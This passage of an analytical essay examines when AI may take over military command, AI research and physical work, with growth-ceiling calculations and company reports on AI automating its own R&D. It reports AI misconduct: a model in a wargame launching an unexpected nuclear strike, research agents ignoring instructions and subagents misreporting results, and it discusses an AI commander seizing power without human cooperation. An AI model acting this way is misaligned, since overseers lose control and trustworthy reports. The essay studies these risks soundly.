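Better models may fix many of these faults, but developers would struggle to prove it. Rivera and colleagues used simulations because detailed records of such decisions are rare. Payne notes that nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and that no crisis between great powers in that time has ended in their use. Historians can therefore study only crises that ended without nuclear war, and this unrepresentative record may make restraint look more reliable than it is. There are more examples of conventional war, but many predate drones and satellites.

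AI could get more practice from simulated wars. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports a senior official's prediction that AI will transform the service's war games. Software could fight thousands of simulated campaigns, but it would learn the designers' assumptions along with any real lessons. Scoring these campaigns is also difficult. *WARBENCH* (2026) warns that most military tests of language models reward tactical success, such as enemy casualties or captured territory, and that systems built to maximise these could repeat the mistakes of past wars of attrition.

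A human enemy will also look for the AI's habits and exploit them. For example, in one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, and its opponent, Gemini, came to predict more restraint. On the 19th turn, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear one. A commander trained on past behaviour is weakest when the enemy does something new, which gives enemies a strong incentive to do so. Human generals make the same mistake, but if an army gave every unit the same AI, all of its units would make it at the same time.

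Political leaders may have their own reasons to prefer human generals. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (Wirth, 2025) says that loyalty to the Communist Party dominates China's defence policy. The Party may hesitate to trust software whose loyalty it cannot check. But a ruler who fears a coup might prefer an AI commander with no ambitions or followers, if he or she was confident of controlling it.

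The law is written for human commanders. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States and China have not joined the court, but customary international law contains a similar rule. A country that removed its human commanders would have nobody to hold responsible for unlawful attacks.

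The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most new weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, though the directive exempts some defensive systems that people supervise. It covers weapons, not planning software, so it wouldn't apply to an AI system that wrote an entire campaign plan.

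The clearest commitment concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. Jensen and colleagues find that seven of the nine nuclear powers, all but Israel and North Korea, have made some commitment of this kind. The US-Chinese statement is not a treaty, provides no means of inspection and covers only the final decision. AI could still assess whether an attack was under way, estimate the enemy's intentions and draft the options, leaving a president a few minutes to choose one.

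As with chief executives, people could remain generals after AI had taken over most of their decisions. Rivera and colleagues expect commanders overwhelmed with information may come to follow an AI adviser's proposals with little thought. A general has less time than a company board to question the advice, and much more to lose from delay.

### The pressure to decide faster

Suppose a staff needs 19 minutes to produce a plan, as in DASH 3, and its commander takes another five to approve it, about a fifth of the total. If software cuts the planning to one minute, approval takes five of the remaining six minutes, so any further gain in speed has to come mainly from the commander. An enemy that lets its software act without approval can respond in one minute instead of six.

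Each side might prefer to keep people in control but fear that the other will not. Neither could easily check, because a system that waits for human approval may look the same from the outside as one that doesn't. Delegation could also make threats more convincing. Payne cites experimental research suggesting that this may be true of nuclear threats, because people have less power to call off the attack when automated systems back the threat.

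Armed forces already let machines make decisions when people are too slow. Some warships and air-defence batteries can fire at incoming missiles automatically, under human supervision, because a crew may have only seconds to react. Cyber operations can move at a similar speed.

Larger decisions face much less of this time pressure. Moving an armoured division takes days, so a commander loses little by spending an extra hour checking the plan. The need for speed therefore favours automating the lower levels of command first. Generals could keep choosing the aims of a campaign while AI controlled more and more of the fighting. That would preserve real human control as long as the fighting itself could not start or widen a war, but a clash between two automated air defences might do so before any general heard of it.

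### A tiny share of wages

It hardly matters for economic growth when AI takes over command. The United States has roughly 800 generals and admirals on active duty. If each cost $300,000 a year in pay and allowances, the total would be $240 million, or about 0.002% of all US wages and salaries. If that share is used as the weight for command in the formula for the ceiling on output, the economy could double in eight years with no AI in command, unless the elasticity of substitution were below about 0.04.

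Restrepo suggests that national security is a bottleneck. Even if it is, the expensive part of defence is making weapons and operating forces, and AI could expand both without a matching increase in the number of generals. Civilian factories don't need generals.

Command matters far more strategically than economically. US forces cost about $1 trillion a year, some 4,000 times as much as their top commanders do. An AI system that commanded an army would already have weapons if it wanted to seize power, whereas one that ran a company would have to obtain them or win over people who had them.

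If an AI commanded an army, human soldiers would be the main remaining safeguard, since they can refuse an order that looks like a coup or a massacre. That safeguard weakens as machines replace soldiers too. Chen reports that Chinese drones and robotic dogs have gained more freedom to move and fire, although people at headquarters keep command. Automating both commanders and soldiers would be most dangerous, because an AI commander could then use force without anyone's cooperation. A country could automate both while its economy was still growing at 3% a year.

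## Will researchers be automated early or late?

Of Kokotajlo's three occupations, research matters most to when growth accelerates, and how early AI takes it over depends partly on the field. AI researchers work almost entirely on computers, while biologists have to grow cells and materials scientists have to make the materials they test. AI could therefore take over much of AI research while most laboratory science still needed people. Progress in AI would then speed up well before progress in medicine or manufacturing.

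### The case for late automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025) that AI will take over a large share of ordinary work before it can take over research. They were responding to the heads of several AI companies, who expect much of AI's benefit to come from research and development (R&D).

Erdil and Barnett first took the 14 tasks that O*NET lists for medical scientists and judged whether AI could do each one by abstract reasoning alone, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical ability. They judged that it could do only six: standardising drug doses, teaching, writing articles, writing grant applications, advising health departments and advising doctors. Of the five tasks that O*NET rates most important, only standardising doses was among the six. The other eight included preparing tissue samples,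 operating electron microscopes, and planning and directing studies. They then had the language model GPT-4.5 label the tasks of 12 common research occupations, with similar results. They concluded that AI able to do everything a researcher does would already be able to do a broad range of more routine jobs.

These labels are better evidence about laboratories than about AI research. Three of the eight tasks are clearly manual: handling toxic materials, preparing samples and operating instruments. Most of the others, such as investigating the cause of a disease, combine physical work with running a long project and interpreting mixed evidence. AI research also involves long projects and mixed evidence, but hardly any physical work. Even in a laboratory, AI could plan the experiments and tell human technicians what to do. That would automate much of the scientist's job, but the experiments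 would take just as long. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* predicts that the pace of experiments will be the main limit on chip research, robotics and biomedical research.

Erdil and Barnett also think people overestimate how much R&D contributes to growth. From 1988 to 2022, US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year. Drawing on official estimates and a study of public research, they attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private R&D and a similar amount to public R&D, which together make up roughly 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment, and much of the rest came from causes such as better management and learning on the job.

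By their figures, a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times as much as a 1% increase in R&D does. Increasing labour tenfold would therefore raise output about fourfold, while increasing R&D tenfold would raise it by about a third. They accept that AI that automated all R&D but nothing else would still add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

This comparison is about which kind of automation is worth most to the economy, but that kind may not come first. An AI company might automate its own research early to get ahead of its rivals, even if automating office work would raise output more.

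The rest of their case is about whether automated AI research would speed itself up. Automated researchers could find better algorithms, which would make AI more capable or cheaper to run, which would allow more and better AI research. In principle, this loop could run on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil and Barnett thought runaway progress of this kind would be about as likely as not if AI research needed only researchers' effort. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. Of the software fields Epoch AI studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental computing and the fastest progress, each at about three to four times a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though it doesn't show how much.

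How far the loop could run depends on the elasticity of substitution between research work and computing power. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used 0.7, a figure for labour and capital in US manufacturing, as an example. At that level, they wrote, the loop would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold.

The formula for the ceiling on output gives a similar answer. If research work and computing power carry equal weight and the stock of chips is fixed, unlimited AI researchers could raise total research effort only about fivefold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If research work carried that weight, the limit would be about 2.6-fold.

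The weak point is the elasticity of 0.7, which comes from a very different industry. If it were 1 or more, there would be no ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues report that a later attempt to measure the elasticity for AI research was inconclusive.

### Why AI research might come early

Critics replied that several features of AI research would bring its automation forward. AI researchers often earn very high salaries, so a company with a small supply of expensive AI workers would gain most by using them for AI research. Research also tolerates mistakes far better than surgery does, so a system could be valuable even if 99 out of every hundred ideas it had were bad. Laws reserve some medical and legal work for humans, but they rarely do so for AI research. AI companies also know this work better than any other and can train their models on their detailed records of it.

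Much of the work also gives the quick feedback that helps developers train AI. If an engineer changes a program to make it run faster, a computer can check within minutes whether it does. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but still usually fail at complex debugging. Models have also become much better at using the code and data behind a published paper to reproduce its results. On CORE-Bench, which tests this, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

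Other parts of AI research give slow feedback. To find out whether a new design works in the largest models, researchers may have to train one, which takes a lot of time and computing power.

Erdil and Barnett had also pointed out that better tools already automate much of the programming in research, yet discoveries had not exploded. Critics replied that people still did the thinking. It takes decades to train a scientist, and nobody can do hard intellectual work for more than several hours a day. AI that replaced scientists, rather than just helping them, would remove those limits. Critics added that AI could ease the shortage of computing power by helping to design better chips, though this would be slower than improving software because the chips would still have to be manufactured.

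Inference Magazine made the argument about computing power in more detail in early 2025. It quoted a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, who guessed that ten times the computing power would make the programme about five times faster. AI researchers would have to run on the same chips as the experiments, so each one would leave less computing power for testing ideas. If their ideas were no better than those of the best human researchers, a company would do best to run none.

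OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Since the company is short of chips, this suggests that it values the AI's work more than the experiments it gave up. But the share could still be small if it was tiny to begin with.

### What the companies report

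O*NET is too vague to measure how much of AI research AI already does. Its first task for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a list of more than sixty tasks at AI companies, in six categories. One category covers running things, for example, and includes watching a training run for faults and keeping large groups of chips working. Epoch AI's researchers rated each task on this scale:

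| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up | Work as they did before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the work and review everything |
| 3 ("collaborates") | Large parts of the task | Direct it closely and join the parts together |
| 4 ("leads") | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
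| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The ratings are subjective, and Epoch AI's researchers point out that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over to start an intelligence explosion. Some of the tasks might disappear. For instance, AI agents may not need to write memos summarising their results if they have other ways of informing one another.

In September 2026 Anthropic used the same scale to measure its own work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at level 5, AI would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

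Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records from July 2026, including messages between staff, and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude then examined how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The figure is therefore based on Claude's own ratings and published by the company that sells Claude. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor important measures.

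The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. Because so much of the work was at level 3 or above, a modest improvement across many tasks could move many of them to level 4 at about the same time. The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would go only about 35% faster. The real gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, since people have to check its work.

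The same month, OpenAI announced a different milestone in *Research acceleration* (2026), saying it had built an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That leaves out much of a researcher's job, and the definition includes no minimum success rate. OpenAI hopes to have a fuller "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

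OpenAI also reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If a researcher has three agents try the same experiment in different ways and discards two of the results, the agents have done a lot of work but not replaced three people.

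Anthropic has the same problem with code. The company says Claude writes about 80% of its code, but reviewing that code has become a bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If people have to read every change before the company uses it, writing changes faster mainly makes the queue for review longer.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies with an interest in appearing to lead the field. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says public information on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. It concludes that the existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the extent of AI R&D automation.

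A direct measure of the pace of progress would be more useful than a count of tasks. Anthropic has reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace. METR, an independent AI evaluator, then examined the company between August and October 2026, using internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. The website Globaia reports the result as progress at about twice the pace, and refers to improvement on well-specified tasks. Both findings could be right, since models could be improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks but not on others, and a recent doubling might not last.

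### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on research that had no automatic score. The agents had to answer the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

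One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and more money for experiments. It could search the web, rent chips, delegate work to other agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

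The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

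The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to their own early approaches, but had tested them badly and drawn conclusions that did not follow. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches, but settled on one after five hours. The other agent considered six ways to detect unfamiliar data and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, after small tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. One of the authors called this a "proof by example", since the failure of a few methods doesn't show that every method would fail.

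More time would probably not have helped. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could check how much was left. They also ignored instructions about how long to explore and the length limit for the papers. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

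However, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the main agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agents noticed every time.

Two papers are a very small sample, and their authors knew that AI had written what they were grading. They had also already answered the questions in their own way. Nobody gave human researchers the same six days for comparison, and the original studies took months. The researchers who designed the experiment disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is close. To check whether the choice of model and software explained the failures, they repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It used its whole budget in just over two days and found a better dataset, but otherwise failed in much the same ways.

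Kirgis and colleagues tested models that are already out of date. They could not test the strongest model Anthropic then offered, because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research. The result is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do now, but the gap between the models' performance on engineering and on judgement was so wide that it probably reflects a real difference in difficulty.

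### The work that still needs people

AI agents now have more difficulty judging research results than coming up with ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and the authors in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment liked the agents' first hypotheses. The agents failed later, when they had to decide whether a disappointing result meant that the idea was wrong or the test was too weak. They also struggled to recognise when a whole approach had failed and they should start again.

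Choosing the question may be harder still, but there is little evidence about it, because researchers supplied the questions in the experiment and people direct OpenAI's research intern. A researcher has to guess which of many possible projects will matter in a year or two, and nobody can score that guess until much later. Companies also have to divide scarce computing power between projects, and one wrong choice could waste months of work.

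This kind of judgement may be trainable. Anthropic compared Claude's choices at decision points in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic also made this measurement itself, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than deciding which project to start.

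If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, developers could train it to do open-ended work by using an AI reviewer's verdicts as the score that such work lacks. Kirgis and colleagues suggest this based on the AI reviewers in the shadow experiment, but warn that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The remaining tasks are the agentic part of the job, so it makes sense that they would be automated last. But the last tasks to be automated in AI research may not be the last in the economy. AI could learn to manage research projects before it can clean a hotel room, and before most firms have reorganised their offices around it.

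### When would faster research sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI improves faster and faster while the number of human researchers and chips stays the same. Automating all of AI research would not guarantee this, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. In fields from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research.

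They measure progress in algorithms by how much less computing power developers need to train a model to a given standard. For the standard of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the requirement fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. An acceleration in this efficiency sustains itself if

(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI) > 1

The **return to research** is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes staff and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.

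**The effect of better algorithms on AI** is the best-measured of the three. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 in the formula.

**The effect of better AI on research effort** is largely unknown. Given the other two values, it has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would have to be more than about 15% more productive with the newer model.

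Suppose a discovery doubles efficiency. Further discoveries are then harder to make, and with a return of 1, research effort has to double to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. The discovery also improves AI by about 4.5 points. If each point adds 9% to research effort, effort rises by only about half, and progress slows unless the company hires more people or buys more chips. If each point adds about 15%, effort roughly doubles and progress continues at the same pace, and if each point adds more, progress speeds up.

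The 9% is a rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

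Even 9% per point is probably too high. People tend to overestimate their productivity gains, and total research effort rises by less than staff productivity because research also depends on chips. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point over the same 16 points.

An average over the whole period could still hide a recent change. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, the average for those points would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

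The threshold is uncertain too. It depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite vary widely. Putting each of them into the formula, with research effort still tripling every year, gives these results:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 18% |
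| 3 times | Initial training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | The whole development process | 13% |
| 10 times | The whole development process | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9%, and progress could already be sustaining its own acceleration. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold since companies began using many coding agents, which would raise the threshold. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing what companies should measure than for deciding whether the threshold has been passed. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and AI researchers, and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

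An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each using half the computing power. If AI nearly eliminated the computing power needed for one but could not improve the other, the total would fall by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that stops in this way a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing programs run faster, and some of that work has a natural limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast.

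Money provides another feedback loop. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data that make the next models better. This already happens at individual companies, and it can speed up progress even if the loop through algorithms is too weak to sustain itself. The loop through money is also easier to interrupt. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 US data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition, according to a report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

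Forecasters have mostly expected no dramatic change soon. In a METR study published in August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of "effective compute" (computing power combined with better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave it 8%. Both forecasts predate the 2026 jump in AI coding.

The economic effect depends on which abilities improve. The feedback loop needs only AI that is good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to easily checked work, such as software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than one that also covers messier work. Companies might then automate much of AI research while most offices and laboratories changed little, with little effect on total output. Erdil and Barnett instead expected waves of automation to disrupt ordinary jobs before AI could take over research.

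Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration could quickly become broad if, for example, an AI system working to improve test scores discovered algorithms that let models learn a new job from very little experience. AI might then soon be able to do most office work, leaving firms and governments little time to adapt.

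## Will physical and personal work outlast office work?

Electricians, nurses and priests could all keep working after AI has taken over chief executives' decisions, but for different reasons. Electricians have to reach behind the walls of buildings that are all different, which robots still do badly. A priest's congregation may not want a machine. Both reasons apply in part to nurses. Frey and Osborne's model gave clergy and nurses a less than 1% chance of being automatable, slightly lower than chief executives, but it gave electricians a 15% chance.

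### Moravec's paradox

The usual reason for expecting physical work to last is Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or pass intelligence tests at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He thought this was because evolution has been improving animals' sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Walking seems easier than reasoning because people inherit an excellent ability to walk but are still bad at reasoning.

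Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, forecasts that AI developers should find it hardest to match skills that are both ancient and important for survival. The human genome holds only about 400 megabytes of information, far too little to specify the strength of each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Evolution must therefore have improved the brain's structure and ways of learning, rather than storing finished skills in it, and it would have improved them most for skills of this kind. For newer skills, developers can make up for AI's less efficient learning by training it on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

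Erdil also suggests, as a rough test, that AI will take over a skill early if outstanding people are much better at it than typical people. Nearly everyone can cross a cluttered room, because evolution has selected strongly for that ability, while the best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as ordinary ones. He therefore expects AI to automate software engineering, writing, composing, the abstract parts of research and much of senior management early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. Teachers and pharmacists work in person but don't need unusual dexterity, so his argument gives little reason to expect their jobs to be automated late.

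Erdil makes an exception for senior management jobs, which he expects people to keep for social and legal reasons while AI makes them much more productive. His predicted order of automation differs from that of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, who expected surgeons to become automatable before AI researchers. It also seems to conflict with his later argument, made with Barnett, that AI will take over much ordinary work before research. The two are compatible if the earlier forecast covers only a researcher's abstract reasoning and the later one covers the whole job, including laboratory work.

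Moravec's rule has a mixed record. Fluent chatbots arrived before household robots, and AI has taken over a lot of programming since Erdil wrote. But deep learning produced a breakthrough in about 2012 in recognising objects in pictures, once a standard example of a skill that computers would struggle with.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the rule on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Most of the tasks they do discuss are easy for one and hard for the other, so the rule seems to work. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* similarly concludes that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to whether it will be easy or hard for computers.

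The fact-checking essay also disputes that reasoning is easy for AI. Computers mastered reasoning first in closed domains such as chess, where the rules never change and every game ends with a clear result. Reasoning about a company or a legal case depends on common sense, which Moravec's followers themselves count among the hard skills. If that is right, running a company may be no easier to automate than plumbing. The AI shopkeepers that sold goods at a loss and made up payment accounts are some evidence for this.

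How long physical work lasts may depend on why robots lag behind people. If evolution gave people much better ways of learning to move, developers may need new algorithms before robots can catch up. If robots mainly lack training data, companies can collect it, and robots could catch up within years.

### Robots in paid work

Driverless taxis are already an ordinary paid service in parts of the United States, even though Moravec's rule suggests that driving should be hard to automate because it requires both perception and movement. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* reports that it provides more than half a million paid rides a week across 15 major cities. That is still small compared with Uber, which was already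 handling more than 200 million trips and deliveries a week in late 2024. KSL's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* attributes Waymo's target of 20,000 vehicles to unnamed sources.

Waymo's cars have a good safety record. In September 2026 the company reported that they had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same cities, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. These are Waymo's own figures, although Quartz (2026) reports that the company's research has passed peer review. Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Deaths are too rare for a reliable comparison, since average US driving over the same distance would cause only three or four.

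It is less clear that the service is cheaper than one with human drivers. In California, nearly 48% of the miles Waymo drove in the third quarter of 2026 had no passenger on board (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Remote staff had to help a stopped car about four times per 100 rides, and other staff charge and maintain the vehicles. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). That loss doesn't show what a driverless ride costs, because the division has other businesses and fast-growing companies often lose money.

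Driving is also a poor guide to other physical work. A car only has to steer, accelerate and brake while avoiding contact with other objects, whereas an electrician has to pull cables through unmapped spaces and judge by feel whether a connection is tight.

Most robots that handle objects work in factories, where engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit them. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number in use rose by 9% in 2025, with more than 600,000 new installations. Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* gives the federation's forecast of 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies steady growth rather than a sudden takeover of manual work. Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025, when it still employed about 1.5 million people. Many of its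 robots carry shelves or parcels across flat floors, and people do much of the picking of individual items.

Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage. Taralej's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian report on the federation's data, says companies worldwide bought about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025. Some were for collecting training data rather than production. Carmakers testing humanoids usually had fewer than ten. Bank of America expected manufacturers to deliver about 90,000 in 2026, but that forecast is better evidence of investors' hopes than of the work humanoids have done.

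A few humanoids do have paying customers. Agility Robotics said in late 2025 that its robots had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in the US state of Georgia, where they repeat much the same movement. Videos show humanoids doing far more varied things, but viewers can't tell how many attempts failed or whether a person was controlling the robot remotely.

Tests give a better idea of robots' reliability than polished videos do. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, AI systems controlled a simulated wheeled humanoid through 50 household tasks, such as tidying and preparing food. The winning system earned only 26% of the available points, even though partly finished tasks earned credit and the organisers had supplied recorded demonstrations of each task. Unfamiliar tasks should be harder still. Robotics has advanced since then, so the score is a poor measure of the best systems in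 late 2026, but it shows how much videos can overstate reliability.

### About half of all wages

Physical work makes up a far larger part of the economy than leadership and research do. Workers in health care, protective and personal services, food service, cleaning, farming, construction, repair, manufacturing and transport together earned about 40% of US wages in May 2023, or about 46% if teachers and librarians are included. These are rough estimates from multiplying the number of workers in each broad group of occupations by their average pay, using figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

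In 2020, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman took a different approach and estimated which jobs people could do entirely from home. Those jobs accounted for 46% of US wages, leaving 54% for jobs that must be done in a particular place. Both estimates put each occupation entirely in one category, although nurses also keep records and architects also visit building sites. A reasonable summary is that about half of US wages go to physical or personal work.

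Suppose AI did unlimited amounts of all other work while people kept doing this half. The ceiling formula from the growth models then gives the following limits on how much output could multiply, where s is again the elasticity of substitution. The limits for leadership and research jobs, which earn 3% of wages, are shown for comparison.

| s | 3% stays human, nobody can move in | Half stays human, nobody can move in | Half stays human, displaced workers move in |
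|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 2 | 4 |

An eight-year doubling needs a ceiling of at least 1.6. If nobody could move into physical work, that would be impossible for any s below about 0.4, compared with 0.12 for the leadership and research jobs. Displaced office workers could move into physical work much more easily than they could become chief executives, since many could learn to deliver parcels or help in a care home within weeks. But even if they all moved and worked equally well, output at s = 0.3 could not triple.

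The result depends on how much of the work AI can't do. Workers in construction, repair, manufacturing, transport, farming, cleaning and food service earn about a quarter of wages. If those were the only jobs still done by people and nobody could move into them, the ceiling at s = 0.3 would be 1.8, just enough for an eight-year doubling. Driverless vehicles would raise the ceiling further, though transport and moving goods account for only about 6% of wages.

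If physical work is automated last, growth could stall soon after AI takes over office work, including that of executives and researchers. This is nearly the opposite of the order that Kokotajlo said would put growth first.

### How fast could robots multiply?

AI could increase how much manual workers can produce before robots can replace them. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society, expect a period in which AI directs manual workers. The workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would tell them what to do next and how to do it better. An untrained person with this equipment might be able to do part of an electrician's job, so electricians' knowledge could lose its value before their manual skill does.

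The researchers estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They get there by assuming that

- individual workers become about twice as productive, since the best manual workers produce 1.5–2 times the average;
- firms become about three times as productive, which is roughly the gap between top firms and average ones;
- twice as many people do manual work, because office jobs have gone.

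If this worked for all physical work, it would raise the ceiling at s = 0.3 from 1.3 to about 13. The middle assumption is the most doubtful, because top firms are often ahead thanks to better machines, locations or products, which other firms can't copy quickly by following advice. The tenfold figure also fits nursing poorly, because a nurse with ten times as many patients would usually give each of them worse care.

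After that, growth would depend on robots and automated factories building more of themselves. Forethought's researchers estimate that the number of robots and factories could double about once a year with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it. They support this with two calculations.

One estimate starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If factories made only more factories and machines, they could double that stock in about two years. This ignores human labour, which makes up roughly half of the costs, but factories without people could run day and night. Better management by AI might then shorten the doubling time to a year or less.

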